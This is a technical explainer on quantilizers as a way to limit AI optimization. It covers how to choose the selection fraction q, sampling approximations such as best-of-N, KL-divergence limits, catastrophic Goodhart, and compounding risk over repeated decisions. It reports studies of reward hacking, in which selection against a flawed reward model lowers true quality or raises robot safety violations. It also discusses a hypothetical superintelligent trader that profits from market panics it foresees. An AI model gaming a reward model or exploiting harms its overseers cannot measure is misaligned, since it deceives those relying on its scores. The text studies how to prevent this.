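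A small q is easier to justify when U has an extreme upper tail. Suppose the share of base actions with a utility above u is 1/u², for u of 1 or more. The mean utility is then 2 and the minimum is 1. If k is 0.1, a tenth of the difference between them, the best q is 0.01. If utilities are instead evenly spread and k is again a tenth of the mean minus the minimum, the best q is about 0.32. Even with an extreme tail, q should stay above zero when the actions form a continuum, as long as k is positive and the base distribution's mean utility is finite. This is because S approaches zero as q does, while k stays the same.

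### Starting from a risk limit

The rule above needs utility and hidden cost in the same units. The version of the bound for events avoids this. It limits an event of base probability ε to a probability of ε/q, so keeping the event to at most δ requires

q ≥ ε/δ.

If human traders crash the market once in 10,000 decisions and people will accept one crash in 1,000, then q must be at least 0.1. If the accepted rate, δ, is lower than the human rate, ε, no q is large enough, and by this standard people shouldn't let even a system that simply imitates the traders act.

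The limit δ applies to each decision. For an agent that makes 250 decisions a year, a 1% limit on the chance of crashing the market during the year means a δ of 0.01/250, or one in 25,000. No q meets that limit, because the traders' ε of one in 10,000 already exceeds it.

Choosing q also requires a value for ε. As with the traders' clean record earlier, n draws without the event rule out only values of ε above about 3/n, so they justify a q no lower than about 3/(nδ). If δ is one in 1,000, q can be as low as 0.3 after 10,000 clean draws and 0.003 after a million.

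This method doesn't use U, so it would allow q = 0.1 even if the best tenth of the actions were hardly better than the rest. The agent would then take on up to ten times the risk for almost no gain. Someone who can estimate both k and ε could calculate q both ways and use the larger value, which for the trading agent is 0.14 rather than 0.1.

An ambitious task, by contrast, needs a small q. If a human succeeds with probability p, a quantilizer succeeds with probability at most p/q, so it can be reliable only if q is no larger than p. Combining this with the risk limit gives ε ≤ pδ, which means that in the human's behaviour the disaster must be rarer than success by a factor of at least 1/δ. That may well be true of making coffee, where the joystick operators succeed half the time. But if the human has a one in a billion chance of finding a cure for cancer, and δ is one in 1,000, the disaster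 must have a base probability of at most one in a trillion, which nobody could check from a record of human behaviour. The difficulty, according to one answer to Altair's LessWrong question *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, is that a designer who wants the AI to do something unlikely can't also restrict it to likely things.

### What people can measure

Developers can measure the utility side of the trade fairly easily for any q by drawing actions from γ, scoring them with U and averaging the scores of the top q share. The base cost is much harder to estimate because it may come almost entirely from rare events. In the trading example, one plan in 10,000 accounts for the whole k of 100. People who carefully examined the consequences of 1,000 random plans would have about a 90% chance of finding no such plan. They would then estimate k at zero and, if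 they followed the rule, maximize U.

Developers don't need to know k if they can measure true value directly, at least on a sample. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use such measurements to set the selection strength for several methods. One is best-of-N, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Raising N strengthens selection, much like lowering q. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of responses that have both a reward-model score and a true reward, and finds the strength past which more selection no longer raises the average true reward. The true reward might come from a better judge that is too expensive to use on every response.

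The search is simple if the average true reward has only one peak. Khalaf and colleagues state that this average changes direction at most once for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but that claim is too general. Suppose the true reward is 10 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-N then averages 4.0 with one draw, 6.1 with three, 0.7 with thirty and 6.3 with a thousand, so the average changes direction twice. The claim does hold, for both best-of-N and quantilizers, if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the score rises.

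In one experiment, researchers had a small language model write 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the score misleading at the top, so that the true reward fell as the score rose. When only the top 5% was affected, a tuned method that chooses at random but favours high scores got about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N once N reached about 50. When a score conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was to leave the model's own distribution unchanged, which is imitation.

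This is probably the most practical way to set the strength of selection when mistakes are common and easy to observe. It does little to prevent the harms quantilizers were meant to limit, because a calibration sample is as likely to miss a rare catastrophe as the sample of 1,000 trading plans was.

According to another reply to Altair's question, people who know the exact distribution of the errors in U could calculate the best percentile and always take the action there instead of drawing at random. The reply adds that the best percentile is sometimes very sensitive to small mistakes about that distribution.

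The amount of data can also limit how small q can be. Carey trained quantilizers to imitate only the top q share of a set of human demonstrations. In Hopper, a simulated robot that hops, q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations, while larger values of q gave little improvement. Hopper had 3,835 demonstrations, so the top 1% is about 38. The other two tasks had 901 and 380, so the top 1% would be about nine and four, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on those tasks. Carey doesn't attribute this to a shortage of data, but four demonstrations of pinball are probably too few for a system to learn to play like the people who gave them.

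### Too large, too small, or hopeless

Stuart Armstrong illustrated how the choice of q can fail with a graph of every action's estimated utility against its hidden cost. In the favourable case, cost stays low across most of the range and rises sharply only near the highest estimated utilities. Even then, q can be too large, so that the agent draws mostly mediocre actions. If the joystick operators made coffee only 5% of the time, a 0.5-quantilizer would make it at most 10% of the time, which would be safe but not very useful.

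If q is too small, every action left in the top share is harmful. In the five-action example, this happens at q = 0.01 if E is the harmful action. Khattar and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, report an example from robot control, where a model proposes N candidate actions and the system picks the one with the best predicted score. As N grew, the system increasingly picked candidates whose predicted scores were too high.

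In Armstrong's hopeless case, high estimates occur only where costs are high, so any selection by U makes things worse. Armstrong's explanation is that people have chosen a terrible utility function. If people know k, the rule for the best q also leads them to imitation in this case. Imitation becomes best once k reaches the mean utility minus the minimum, and k is at least that large when hidden cost rises at least as fast as estimated utility.

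The three cases can look identical from U and γ alone, so a designer who sees disappointing results at q = 0.1 can't tell from the estimates whether to raise q, lower it or start again with a different utility function. Lowering q is also always tempting, because estimated earnings always go up and the added harm is, by definition, hidden.

Armstrong also suggested a variant that accepts every action within a set distance of the maximum utility, instead of a set share of actions. This avoids mediocre actions but is more likely to leave only costly ones. The two methods differ little for the evenly spread trading plans, since the plans within 1% of the top profit make up about 1% of all plans. In the five-action example, only E comes within 90% of the maximum, so the variant is a maximizer. The variant's cost limit is k divided by the base probability of the actions it accepts, which the designer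 doesn't fix in advance.

For this reason Armstrong paired the variant with a capped utility function and a task that has a known safe solution. The AI might get maximum utility for making one paperclip, with simple machinery for melting and stretching steel nearby. If one safe plan comes near the cap, many similar plans probably do too. Capping utility at 6 in the example makes D and E tie for the maximum, and drawing between them in proportion to γ is exactly the 0.1-quantilizer. The designers still have to predict correctly that a safe plan exists, but that is a reasonable expectation when the task is to make a paperclip.

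### Selection strength in bits

The fraction q also measures how hard the agent selects. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed scoring an outcome by the probability p that a random draw would do at least as well. The optimization power is log₂(1/p) bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of getting the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so p is 1/4 and the power is 2 bits.

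With random draws taken from γ, every action above a q-quantilizer's threshold scores at least log₂(1/q) bits on this measure. The minimum is 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits at q = 0.01. Halving q raises this minimum by one bit and doubles the bound on expected cost.

The increase in expected U from each bit depends on the distribution of estimates. The table assumes that U follows a bell curve under γ and measures everything in standard deviations of U. The last column gives the value of k for which each q is the best choice under the rule above.

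| q | Bits | Average U above the mean | k for which this q is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.75 | 0.047 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 2.67 | 0.0034 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 3.37 | 0.00028 |

The first bit, which lowers q from 1 to 0.5, raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations. Going from 6.6 to 10 bits, which lowers q from 0.01 to 0.001, raises it by 0.7 and multiplies the cost limit by ten. To justify q = 0.01 here, people would need to believe that the hidden harm in ordinary human behaviour averages about 1/300 of a standard deviation.

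### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with few bits?

In a November 2021 LessWrong post, "Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output", itaibn0 used a similar count of bits to argue that quantilizing adds nothing new. itaibn0 claimed that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does about as well at any goal as a perfect maximizer limited to strategies that can be described in at most n bits, give or take a constant number of bits. People at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and had generally found that unsatisfactory, so itaibn0 judged quantilizers a failure.

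A quantilizer with q of about 2⁻ⁿ does roughly as well as a maximizer limited to strategies that take n bits to describe. Suppose the base distribution consists of random strategies, and an n-bit strategy turns up about once in 2ⁿ draws. The best n-bit strategy then has a base probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q no larger than this draws only strategies that are at least as good. Conversely, suppose a pseudorandom generator samples a fixed list of strategies from the base distribution. If the list is a few times 2ⁿ entries long, it almost certainly includes a strategy from the top 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution. Giving that strategy's position takes roughly n bits, plus a constant for the generator, so a maximizer with that many bits can find a strategy that the quantilizer could have drawn.

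Readers replied that this depends on the base distribution. If the base is random strategies, a useful plan and a dangerous one of the same length are equally improbable, so any q small enough to reach the useful plan also reaches the dangerous one, and the objection is a good one. If the base is human actions, a useful plan can be common and a dangerous one extremely rare, whatever their lengths as programs. One reader described a 0.25-quantilizer over the joystick operators as technically equivalent to an imitator of humans plus a superintelligence that can output only two bits, which are the imitator's random seed. The superintelligence can choose only among a few things the operators might have done anyway, which is a much tighter restriction than limiting it to two-bit programs of its own.

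The equivalence also covers only the two agents' performance on U, not the hidden harm they do. Suppose a maximizer gets a fixed list of 100 random trading plans out of the 10,000, and the most profitable plan crashes the market. That plan has about a 1 in 100 chance of being on the list, which matches the 0.01-quantilizer's chance of drawing it. But if the plan is on the list, the maximizer crashes the market every time it acts, while the quantilizer's chance is still 1 in 100 at each draw.

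## Approximating a quantilizer by sampling, and how best-of-N and KL limits compare

Following the four steps that define a quantilizer requires ranking all the actions and knowing the base probability of each. This is feasible for five actions or 10,000 trading plans, but nobody can list every page of text a language model might write. It is easy, however, to sample a single page from the model, and a second model can score it. Two algorithms use only these samples and scores to produce a quantilizer or something close to it.

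### Drawing until an action passes

Suppose the agent knows the threshold utility t that marks off the top fraction q of γ. It draws actions from γ one at a time until it accepts one. It rejects actions that score below t, accepts those that score above t, and accepts those that score exactly t only part of the time. This makes it exactly a q-quantilizer, because the action it takes is a draw from γ restricted to the top fraction q. In the five-action example at q = 0.2, it always accepts D and E and accepts C half the time, so it accepts 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.2 of its draws.

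The agent needs 1/q draws on average. At q = 0.01 the average is 100 draws, but about 1% of the time the agent needs more than 460. An agent with a deadline can stop after a fixed number of rejected draws and accept one fresh draw from γ, whatever its score. Huang and colleagues use this fallback in a similar sampler. The fallback preserves the probability cap because the resulting policy is a mixture of a quantilizer and an imitator.

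The agent can estimate t by drawing n test actions and using the m-th best score. With n = 100 and m = 10, the share of γ that passes is about 10% on average, but it can easily be 5% or 16%. Errors in the two directions don't cancel, because the top actions become 20 times as likely if only 5% passes, but still 6.7 times as likely if 15% does. For a continuum of actions, the average of this factor over all possible test samples is n/(m − 1), which is 11.1 instead of 10. Using the eleventh-best score makes it exactly 10. With m = 1 the average is infinite, so an agent that keeps drawing until it beats the best of its test sample has no bound on its expected cost.

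A trading agent that has the same γ every day can estimate the threshold once from a large test sample and reuse it. A language model needs a new threshold for each prompt because its distribution of responses changes with the prompt.

### Keeping the best few of a sample

The second algorithm doesn't need a threshold:

1. Draw n actions from γ.
2. Keep the m with the highest estimated utility, where m is at least qn.
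3. Pick one of those m at random.

This is only approximately a q-quantilizer, but it satisfies the 1/q bound exactly. Each of the n draws has probability γ(a) of being a given action a. If a particular draw is a, the agent picks that draw with probability 1/m if it is among the best m, and never otherwise. Adding up over the n draws gives

P(a) ≤ n × γ(a) × (1/m) = (n/m) γ(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Another proof uses only costs. The n draws have a total expected hidden cost of nk. The m draws that the agent keeps have at most that total, and the agent picks one of them at random, so its expected cost is at most nk/m.

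Neither argument assumes that the draws are independent. If a language model writes 100 nearly identical answers, selecting among them gains very little, but the bound still holds as long as each answer on its own has the distribution γ. However, m must be rounded up. At q = 0.1 with 25 draws, m has to be 3, because keeping only 2 would allow a factor of 12.5 instead of 10.

To see how much utility the approximation loses, suppose U is an action's rank in the base distribution, uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. The expected average utility of the best m of n draws is then 1 − (m + 1)/(2(n + 1)).

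| Draws n | Kept m | Average U |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.929 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.946 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.9495 |
| Exact 0.1-quantilizer | – | 0.95 |

Every row has the same bound, ten times the base cost, so extra draws bring the policy closer to a true quantilizer without allowing more harm.

### Best-of-N

The first row of the table is best-of-N with N = 10. Best-of-N draws N actions and takes the one with the highest estimated utility, so it is the second algorithm with m = 1. It therefore never makes an action more than N times as likely as it is under γ, and its expected hidden cost is at most Nk.

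*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a slightly tighter limit for single responses. If a response has base probability p, best-of-N returns it with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the chance that it appears among the N draws. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the same limit in terms of ranks. Best-of-N multiplies the density at rank u by N × u^(N−1), which reaches N only at the top rank.

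A 1/N-quantilizer has the same guarantee and earns more, as the optimality theorem requires.

| Policy | B | C | D | E | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 14.2 |
| One of the best 10 of 100 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 15.2 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 15.4 |

Best-of-10 also takes A about once in 10,000 times. It falls behind because 35% of the time none of its ten draws comes from the top tenth of γ. Once the agent knows the threshold, the rejection method avoids this and also uses ten draws on average. Best-of-10 is safer if the harm is on D, because it takes D less often than the quantilizer does.

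The agent has to draw a new set of N actions each time it acts. The earlier maximizer with a fixed list of 100 random trading plans is in effect best-of-100 with the list drawn only once, so if the list happens to include a plan that crashes the market, the maximizer can choose that plan every day.

Best-of-N's weakness is that N controls both the amount of computing and the strength of selection. Using more computing to raise N from 100 to 10,000 also raises the bound on expected cost from 100k to 10,000k. A developer could instead draw 10,000 actions and pick one at random from the best 100, which leaves the bound at 100k.

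### Limits on KL divergence

Developers of language models often limit a different quantity. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model to earn a high score from a reward model and subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the model they started with. For a policy P, this divergence is

Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/γ(a)),

which is the average, over the actions the policy takes, of the logarithm of the factor by which it has changed their probability. A q-quantilizer has a divergence of ln(1/q) if no action is split at the threshold, because it raises every action it takes by the same factor. For best-of-N with a continuum of actions, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

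A limit on this average does not cap the factor by which a policy can raise a single action's probability. Suppose a policy raises one action's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² and scales the others down slightly. The divergence is 0.01 × ln(10,000) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999), or about 0.08 nats. If that action carries all the hidden cost, the expected cost is 10,000 times the base cost. A quantilizer with the same divergence has a q of 0.92, so it multiplies expected cost by at most 1.09.

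The table shows how likely an event can become under each kind of limit.

| Base probability of the event | Highest probability with a KL limit of 0.082 nats | Highest probability for a quantilizer with the same divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.3% | 0.11% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.00011% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.4% | about 1 in a trillion |

A KL limit offers some protection, since none of these events becomes likely. But if a disaster's probability under the base distribution drops from one in a million to one in a trillion, the maximum probability the KL limit allows drops only from 1% to 0.4%. This is a serious drawback if we trust γ because people almost never do anything catastrophic.

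The problem also arises with policies that aren't contrived. In the five-action example, a 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of 2.3 nats. The policy with the highest expected utility for that divergence takes action E about 64% of the time, compared with 10% for the quantilizer.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, policies can achieve arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. Heavy-tailed means that the share of actions above a given score falls more slowly than any exponential as the score rises.

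For example, suppose the share of base actions with a score above x is 1/x², for x of 1 or more, so that the average score is 2. One action in a million scores above 1,000, and those actions average 2,000. A policy that takes them 1% of the time and otherwise follows γ averages about 22, and its KL divergence from γ is 0.08 nats. A policy that instead takes actions scoring above 100,000 once in 10,000 times also averages about 22, with a divergence of only 0.001 nats. A quantilizer with a divergence of 0.08 nats averages 2.08. If the extreme scores are errors, the first two policies score about ten times higher than the base policy but are no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

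The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also tested open reward models and found mostly light tails. They searched for text that one model, Starling 7B-alpha, would badly overrate. A policy that used the best example they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 in average reward, at a divergence of 13.35 nats. KL penalties may therefore keep the *reward* under control in current systems. This result isn't evidence about hidden costs, because harms that the reward model doesn't measure can have arbitrarily heavy tails.

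Quantilizers can also fail when the errors in the score are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues study an agent that acts at random among all actions above a threshold score, which is what a quantilizer does. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough and independent of true utility, the agent's average true utility falls back to the base average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q then takes on more risk than an imitator without achieving more true utility on average, although its expected hidden cost is still at most k/q.

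A designer who cared about the average of U would have a reason to prefer best-of-N to a quantilizer. When U is the rank, best-of-10 averages 0.909 with a KL divergence of 1.40 nats, while a quantilizer with the same divergence averages 0.877. The policy with the highest average U for a given divergence makes P(a) proportional to γ(a) × e^(U(a)/β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, this policy can make an action up to about 22,000 times as likely as it is under γ. Huang and colleagues point out that rejection sampling from this policy then needs a similarly large number of draws. With a chi-squared penalty of the same weight, the largest factor is about 10.

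Replacing raw scores with ranks largely solves the problem, because the best policy for the KL penalty then multiplies no action's probability by much more than 1/β. Khalaf and colleagues approximate this policy with Best-of-Poisson, which takes little compute. It is best-of-N with N set to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum for any policy with the same average score. It also satisfies the probability cap, by the same proof as before, with 1/q equal to the average N.

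### When more draws make the answer worse

Most research on best-of-N focuses on how good the chosen answers are on average, rather than how much hidden harm they could do. Researchers often find that as N grows, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality rises for a while and then falls. Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the hacking threshold.

In their most realistic experiment, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The researchers treated the score from a larger reward model, trained on human preferences, as the true reward. They used this model to label pairs of responses, then trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 of these pairs, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. When the small models selected the responses, the true reward often rose and then fell as N increased. Limiting N, or choosing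 randomly with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked, kept the true reward near its peak.

Huang and colleagues use the probability cap to explain the fall. Their limit on the expected overestimate grows with the square root of the policy's average value of P(a)/γ(a). Under best-of-N that ratio never exceeds N, so the overestimate is at most ε√N, where ε² is the reward model's average squared error. They also construct cases where the loss grows at about this rate. If hidden costs are known only to average k, the corresponding limit is Nk, which grows much faster.

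Huang and colleagues also ran best-of-N with N = 8,192 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered a small language model's accuracy by 5.6%, while their own method, which uses a chi-squared penalty, raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the penalized method by 12.4%. If the reward model is good enough, best-of-N can apparently still improve accuracy at a very large N, at least on problems with checkable answers.

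In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) correct the scores instead. They train a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal representation of each response. The network's error is larger on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of it from each response's score before applying best-of-N. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model.

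| Test | Selection by | Accuracy at the best N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| MATH-500 | Reward model with penalty | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward model | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward model with penalty | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The penalty works well on GSM8K, where the network learned what a typical response looks like. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, Yu and colleagues got much better results by ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response. At N = 512, that response was right 22.1% of the time.

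The bound on expected hidden cost depends only on how the agent samples. The penalty changes the ranking but not the sampling, so the bound at N = 512 is 512k with or without it. The penalty may well reduce actual harm if harmful responses tend to be unusual ones that the network fails to predict.

*Whether or Where?* suggests that the rise and fall may be less common than these experiments imply. Gui and colleagues proved that the curve of best-of-N's average true reward against N can't have more turning points than the curve of responses' average true reward against their score rank. The single-peak claim discussed earlier is the special case where the rank curve turns at most once.

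They then examined public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code. In one of the six, correctness peaked at N = 2 and fell by 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. In three others, any selection made the results worse. When the researchers chose a maximum N on half the data and tested it on the other half, correctness on the six was about 9 points higher than when always using N = 32.

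Gui and colleagues also warn against assuming that a rising curve will keep rising beyond the largest N tested. If a reward model goes wrong only in the top 1/10,000 of responses, the error is hard to notice in a test at N = 32, because it can change the average true reward by at most 0.32% of its range. This is the same ε/q bound that limits the harm from such an error, since best-of-32 makes those responses at most 32 times as likely.

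The robot-control experiments by Khattar and colleagues, mentioned earlier, measured harm more directly. They covered 60 simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle objects while following safety rules, such as not touching a simulated human hand. At each decision, the robot's model proposed N short sequences of movements, and a simulator with deliberately added errors scored them for progress and safety. Across all tasks and error types, raising N from 1 to 75 increased safe completions from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered rule violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an error-free simulator, violations fell to 4.5%.

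More selection therefore helped overall, but it could do serious damage on individual tasks. In a banana-placing task, violations rose from 40% to 80% as N went from 5 to 50. The researchers chose such cases because the effect was strong, and each rests on ten runs per setting. A separate analysis reused the same saved decisions at every N and considered only actions that the simulator predicted to be safe. The number of decisions that still led to an unsafe action rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. This was an increase by a factor of 1.7, while the cap on the probability of each unsafe action rose by a factor of 15.

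The 1/q bound is uninformative for failures this common. Even if the robot made just one selection per episode, the bound would be 75 times a base rate of 10.3%, which is far above 1. The bound becomes useful for events too rare to measure in experiments like these, with 600 test runs.

### Small fractions, and training instead of sampling

Taylor had suggested sampling when q is not too low. Christiano replied that the concern was about cases where drawing 1/q samples is too slow, because people want the AI to do a real search. A search can build a good plan step by step, but sampling finds one only if γ happens to produce the whole plan in a single draw.

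Language models can already produce thousands of draws for one prompt, so values of q around 1/10,000 are practical for short answers. But a task that a human would accomplish once in a billion attempts would need about a billion draws. At one draw per second, that would take about 32 years, and each draw might be a complete research plan that takes a lot of work to score. The best-of-N shortcut has the same problem, because N must be about as large as 1/q.

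The alternative is to train a model that behaves like a quantilizer without drawing many samples each time. How to do this is an open problem, as a co-author of Forethought's proposal remarked in 2026. An obvious approach is to generate examples with one of the sampling algorithms and train a model to imitate them. The sampled examples stay within the cap, but the trained model's outputs are not guaranteed to.

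The usual training loss can miss a large increase in the probability of a rare action because, like KL divergence, it is an average. It measures how much probability the model gives to the examples. Suppose a model imitates the quantilizer 99% of the time and otherwise takes one harmful action that has a probability of 10⁻⁶ under the quantilizer. Its loss is higher than a perfect imitator's by at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, but the harmful action is now 10,000 times as likely. Training could easily leave an error of that size. Developers would have to look for the overused action itself, which is the purpose of Christiano's and Taylor's adversarial games.

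The quantilizers in Carey (2019) learned by imitation and outperformed maximizers on all three simulated tasks: Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball. In Hopper, the maximizer earned its reward by leaning forward until it fell over. The quantilizers beat plain imitation only in Hopper, although the theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball.

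## Where the guarantee gives little protection

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most k/q, which still allows a lot of harm if k is large, or if the agent draws many times and each draw brings its own factor of 1/q. MIRI acknowledged both problems when it announced Taylor's paper, and said quantilization was not a "magic bullet". The rule works badly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and its performance depends heavily on the choice of base distribution.

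### Ordinary actions with enormous side effects

Small acts can have large consequences through long chains of events (butterfly effects). A trader who sells at noon instead of one o'clock changes who else trades that day, who stays late at the office and, eventually, who meets whom. In a 2015 post, Taylor raised the possibility that most ordinary actions end up either very good or very bad in this way. Ordinary human behaviour would then have a high expected cost, cancelled by an equally high expected benefit. Taylor worried that a quantilizer might keep most of the cost without the benefit.

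Suppose each of the 10,000 trading plans, with profits of $1 to $10,000, also has a hidden effect worth $100,000, harmful for half of the plans and beneficial for the other half. The human's harms and benefits cancel on average, leaving an average profit of about $5,000. A 0.1-quantilizer makes an average trading profit of about $9,500, but its average hidden effect depends on how many of the 1,000 most profitable plans are harmful.

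| Harmful share of the top 1,000 plans | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Profit plus net hidden effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $9,500 |
| 52.25% | $52,250 | $47,750 | $5,000 |
| 60% | $60,000 | $40,000 | −$10,500 |
| 100% | $100,000 | $0 | −$90,500 |

If more than about 52% of the top plans are harmful, the quantilizer does worse than the human. The theorem doesn't rule out even the case in the last row of the table. If cost includes only harms, k is $50,000 and the bound at q = 0.1 is $500,000, five times the most harm any plan can do. If cost is the net effect, k is zero, but half of the plans have a negative cost, so the proof doesn't apply.

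The outcome in the last row is very unlikely if the ranking is unrelated to the butterfly effects, because close to half of the top plans would then be harmful and the effects would still roughly cancel. The danger comes from an agent that can foresee these effects, and Taylor had in mind a superintelligence that could predict which actions would turn out well. Such an agent might work out that selling at noon will lead, through a hundred small steps, to a market panic next spring from which it can profit. U includes the profit but not the harm from the panic, so the plan ranks near the top. A human trader can't see that far ahead, and so chooses plans that cause panics about as often as plans that prevent them. The base distribution gives no protection here, because selling at noon is an ordinary thing to do.

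Doing nothing isn't clearly safer. Under the rule for guaranteed value, this agent would not trade, since k is ten times the average profit. But leaving the money in cash also changes the course of events. If we measure harm against the outcome of doing nothing, k depends on what that outcome would be, which nobody could know in advance. Ignoring profits, if inaction leads to the good result, half of the plans are $200,000 worse and k is $100,000. If it leads to the bad result, no plan is worse and k is zero.

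Carey thinks that for a fully general, autonomous task, hidden costs and hidden benefits should both count as unlimited, which leaves exact imitation as the only policy with a guarantee. Imitation could produce a machine that thinks like a person but faster, though not one that thinks better. For narrower tasks, Carey considers it an open question whether quantilizing is suitable. One condition is that the agent must not make large, unseen benefits rarer than they are under human control, and this seems hard to check.

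Taylor asked whether "false thermodynamic miracles" might help, but did not work out a design. These would make an AI act as if it believed in some extremely improbable physical event. A cruder precaution would be to limit the agent's foresight. An agent that estimates profit only from the next day's prices can't favour a plan on account of a panic next spring, but it also can't plan for next spring at all.

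### Many draws instead of one

The proof covers a single draw. Taylor gives an example with two draws, in which an agent plays two independent games. In each game, it names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that number. The base distribution is uniform in both games, and q is 0.125.

If the agent quantilizes each game separately, both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1. Under the base distribution, both numbers land in that range with probability 0.125 × 0.125 = 1/64. If all the hidden cost lies on such pairs, the agent's expected cost is 64 times the base cost.

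The agent could instead treat the pair of numbers as one action and draw from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5. Each of these pairs is then eight times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected cost is at most eight times the base cost, whichever pairs are harmful.

| Policy | Average total earned | Largest possible multiple of the base cost |
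|---|---|---|
| Imitate in both games | 1 | 1 |
| Quantilize each game at q = 0.125 | 1.875 | 64 |
| Quantilize the pair at q = 0.125 | 1.667 | 8 |
| Quantilize each game at q = 0.354 | 1.646 | 8 |

The last row sets q to the square root of 0.125, the smallest value that keeps the factor at 8 when the agent quantilizes the games separately. The agent earns slightly less this way than by quantilizing the pair, as the optimality theorem requires.

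The same multiplication works for any number of games. In each of n separate draws, the agent makes an action at most 1/q times as likely as under γ, so the probability of a whole sequence is at most

(γ(a₁)/q) × (γ(a₂)/q) × … × (γ(aₙ)/q) = γ(a₁) γ(a₂) … γ(aₙ) / qⁿ.

If k is now the base cost of the whole sequence of n draws, the expected cost is at most k/qⁿ. At q = 0.5, the factor 1/qⁿ is about 1,000 for ten draws and about 10⁷⁵ for 250. The robots described earlier picked the best of N candidates at every decision in a task. Even with N = 5, ten decisions would allow a factor of nearly ten million.

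Treating the whole sequence as one action restores the limit, but the agent then gains very little at each step. For example, suppose an agent chooses from the 10,000 trading plans on each of 250 days, and people will accept a factor of 10 for the year.

| How the agent chooses | Average daily profit | Factor for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate | $5,000 | 1 |
| Quantilize each day at q = 0.991 | $5,046 | about 10 |
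| Quantilize the whole year at q = 0.1 | about $5,320 | 10 |
| Quantilize each day at q = 0.1 | $9,500 | 10²⁵⁰ |

A q of 0.1 allows 3.3 bits of selection, which have to cover all 250 days. If the agent draws each day's plan separately, it can drop only the worst 0.9% of plans each day. Quantilizing the year as a whole is better, but it still adds only about 6% to the human's profit. Someone who wants a large improvement on every day therefore can't also have a small factor in the bound for every harm that could build up over the year.

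### When costs add up

The bound of k/qⁿ holds even if harm depends on the whole sequence of decisions in an arbitrary way. In many cases, though, each decision does its own damage regardless of the others, so the total cost is c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ). The ordinary bound then applies to each term, and the expected total is at most 1/q times the human's expected total, however many decisions there are. Suppose the human trader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing 1,000,000 units of damage on any day. The human's expected cost over 250 days is 25,000, and a 0.1-quantilizer that draws afresh each day has an expected cost of at most 250,000.

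This reasoning requires independent games as well as additive costs. If Monday's trades leave the firm deep in debt, an ordinary trade on Tuesday may be far more dangerous than it was for the human, who would never have been in that position. Vanessa Kosoy later defined a version of quantilizing for Markov decision processes, in which an agent's actions change its future situation. In her version, the unknown cost adds up over the situations the agent encounters, and the cap applies to how often it encounters each one.

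Some costs fall between additive and arbitrary. If the total cost is a sum of non-negative terms, and each term depends on at most m independent decisions, the expected cost can rise by a factor of at most 1/qᵐ, by the same multiplication as before. For example, if damage occurs only when the agent makes oversized sales on two consecutive days, m is 2, and a 0.1-quantilizer can raise the expected damage by a factor of at most 100, whether it trades for a week or a decade. To rely on this bound, people would still have to be confident that no harm depends on longer patterns.

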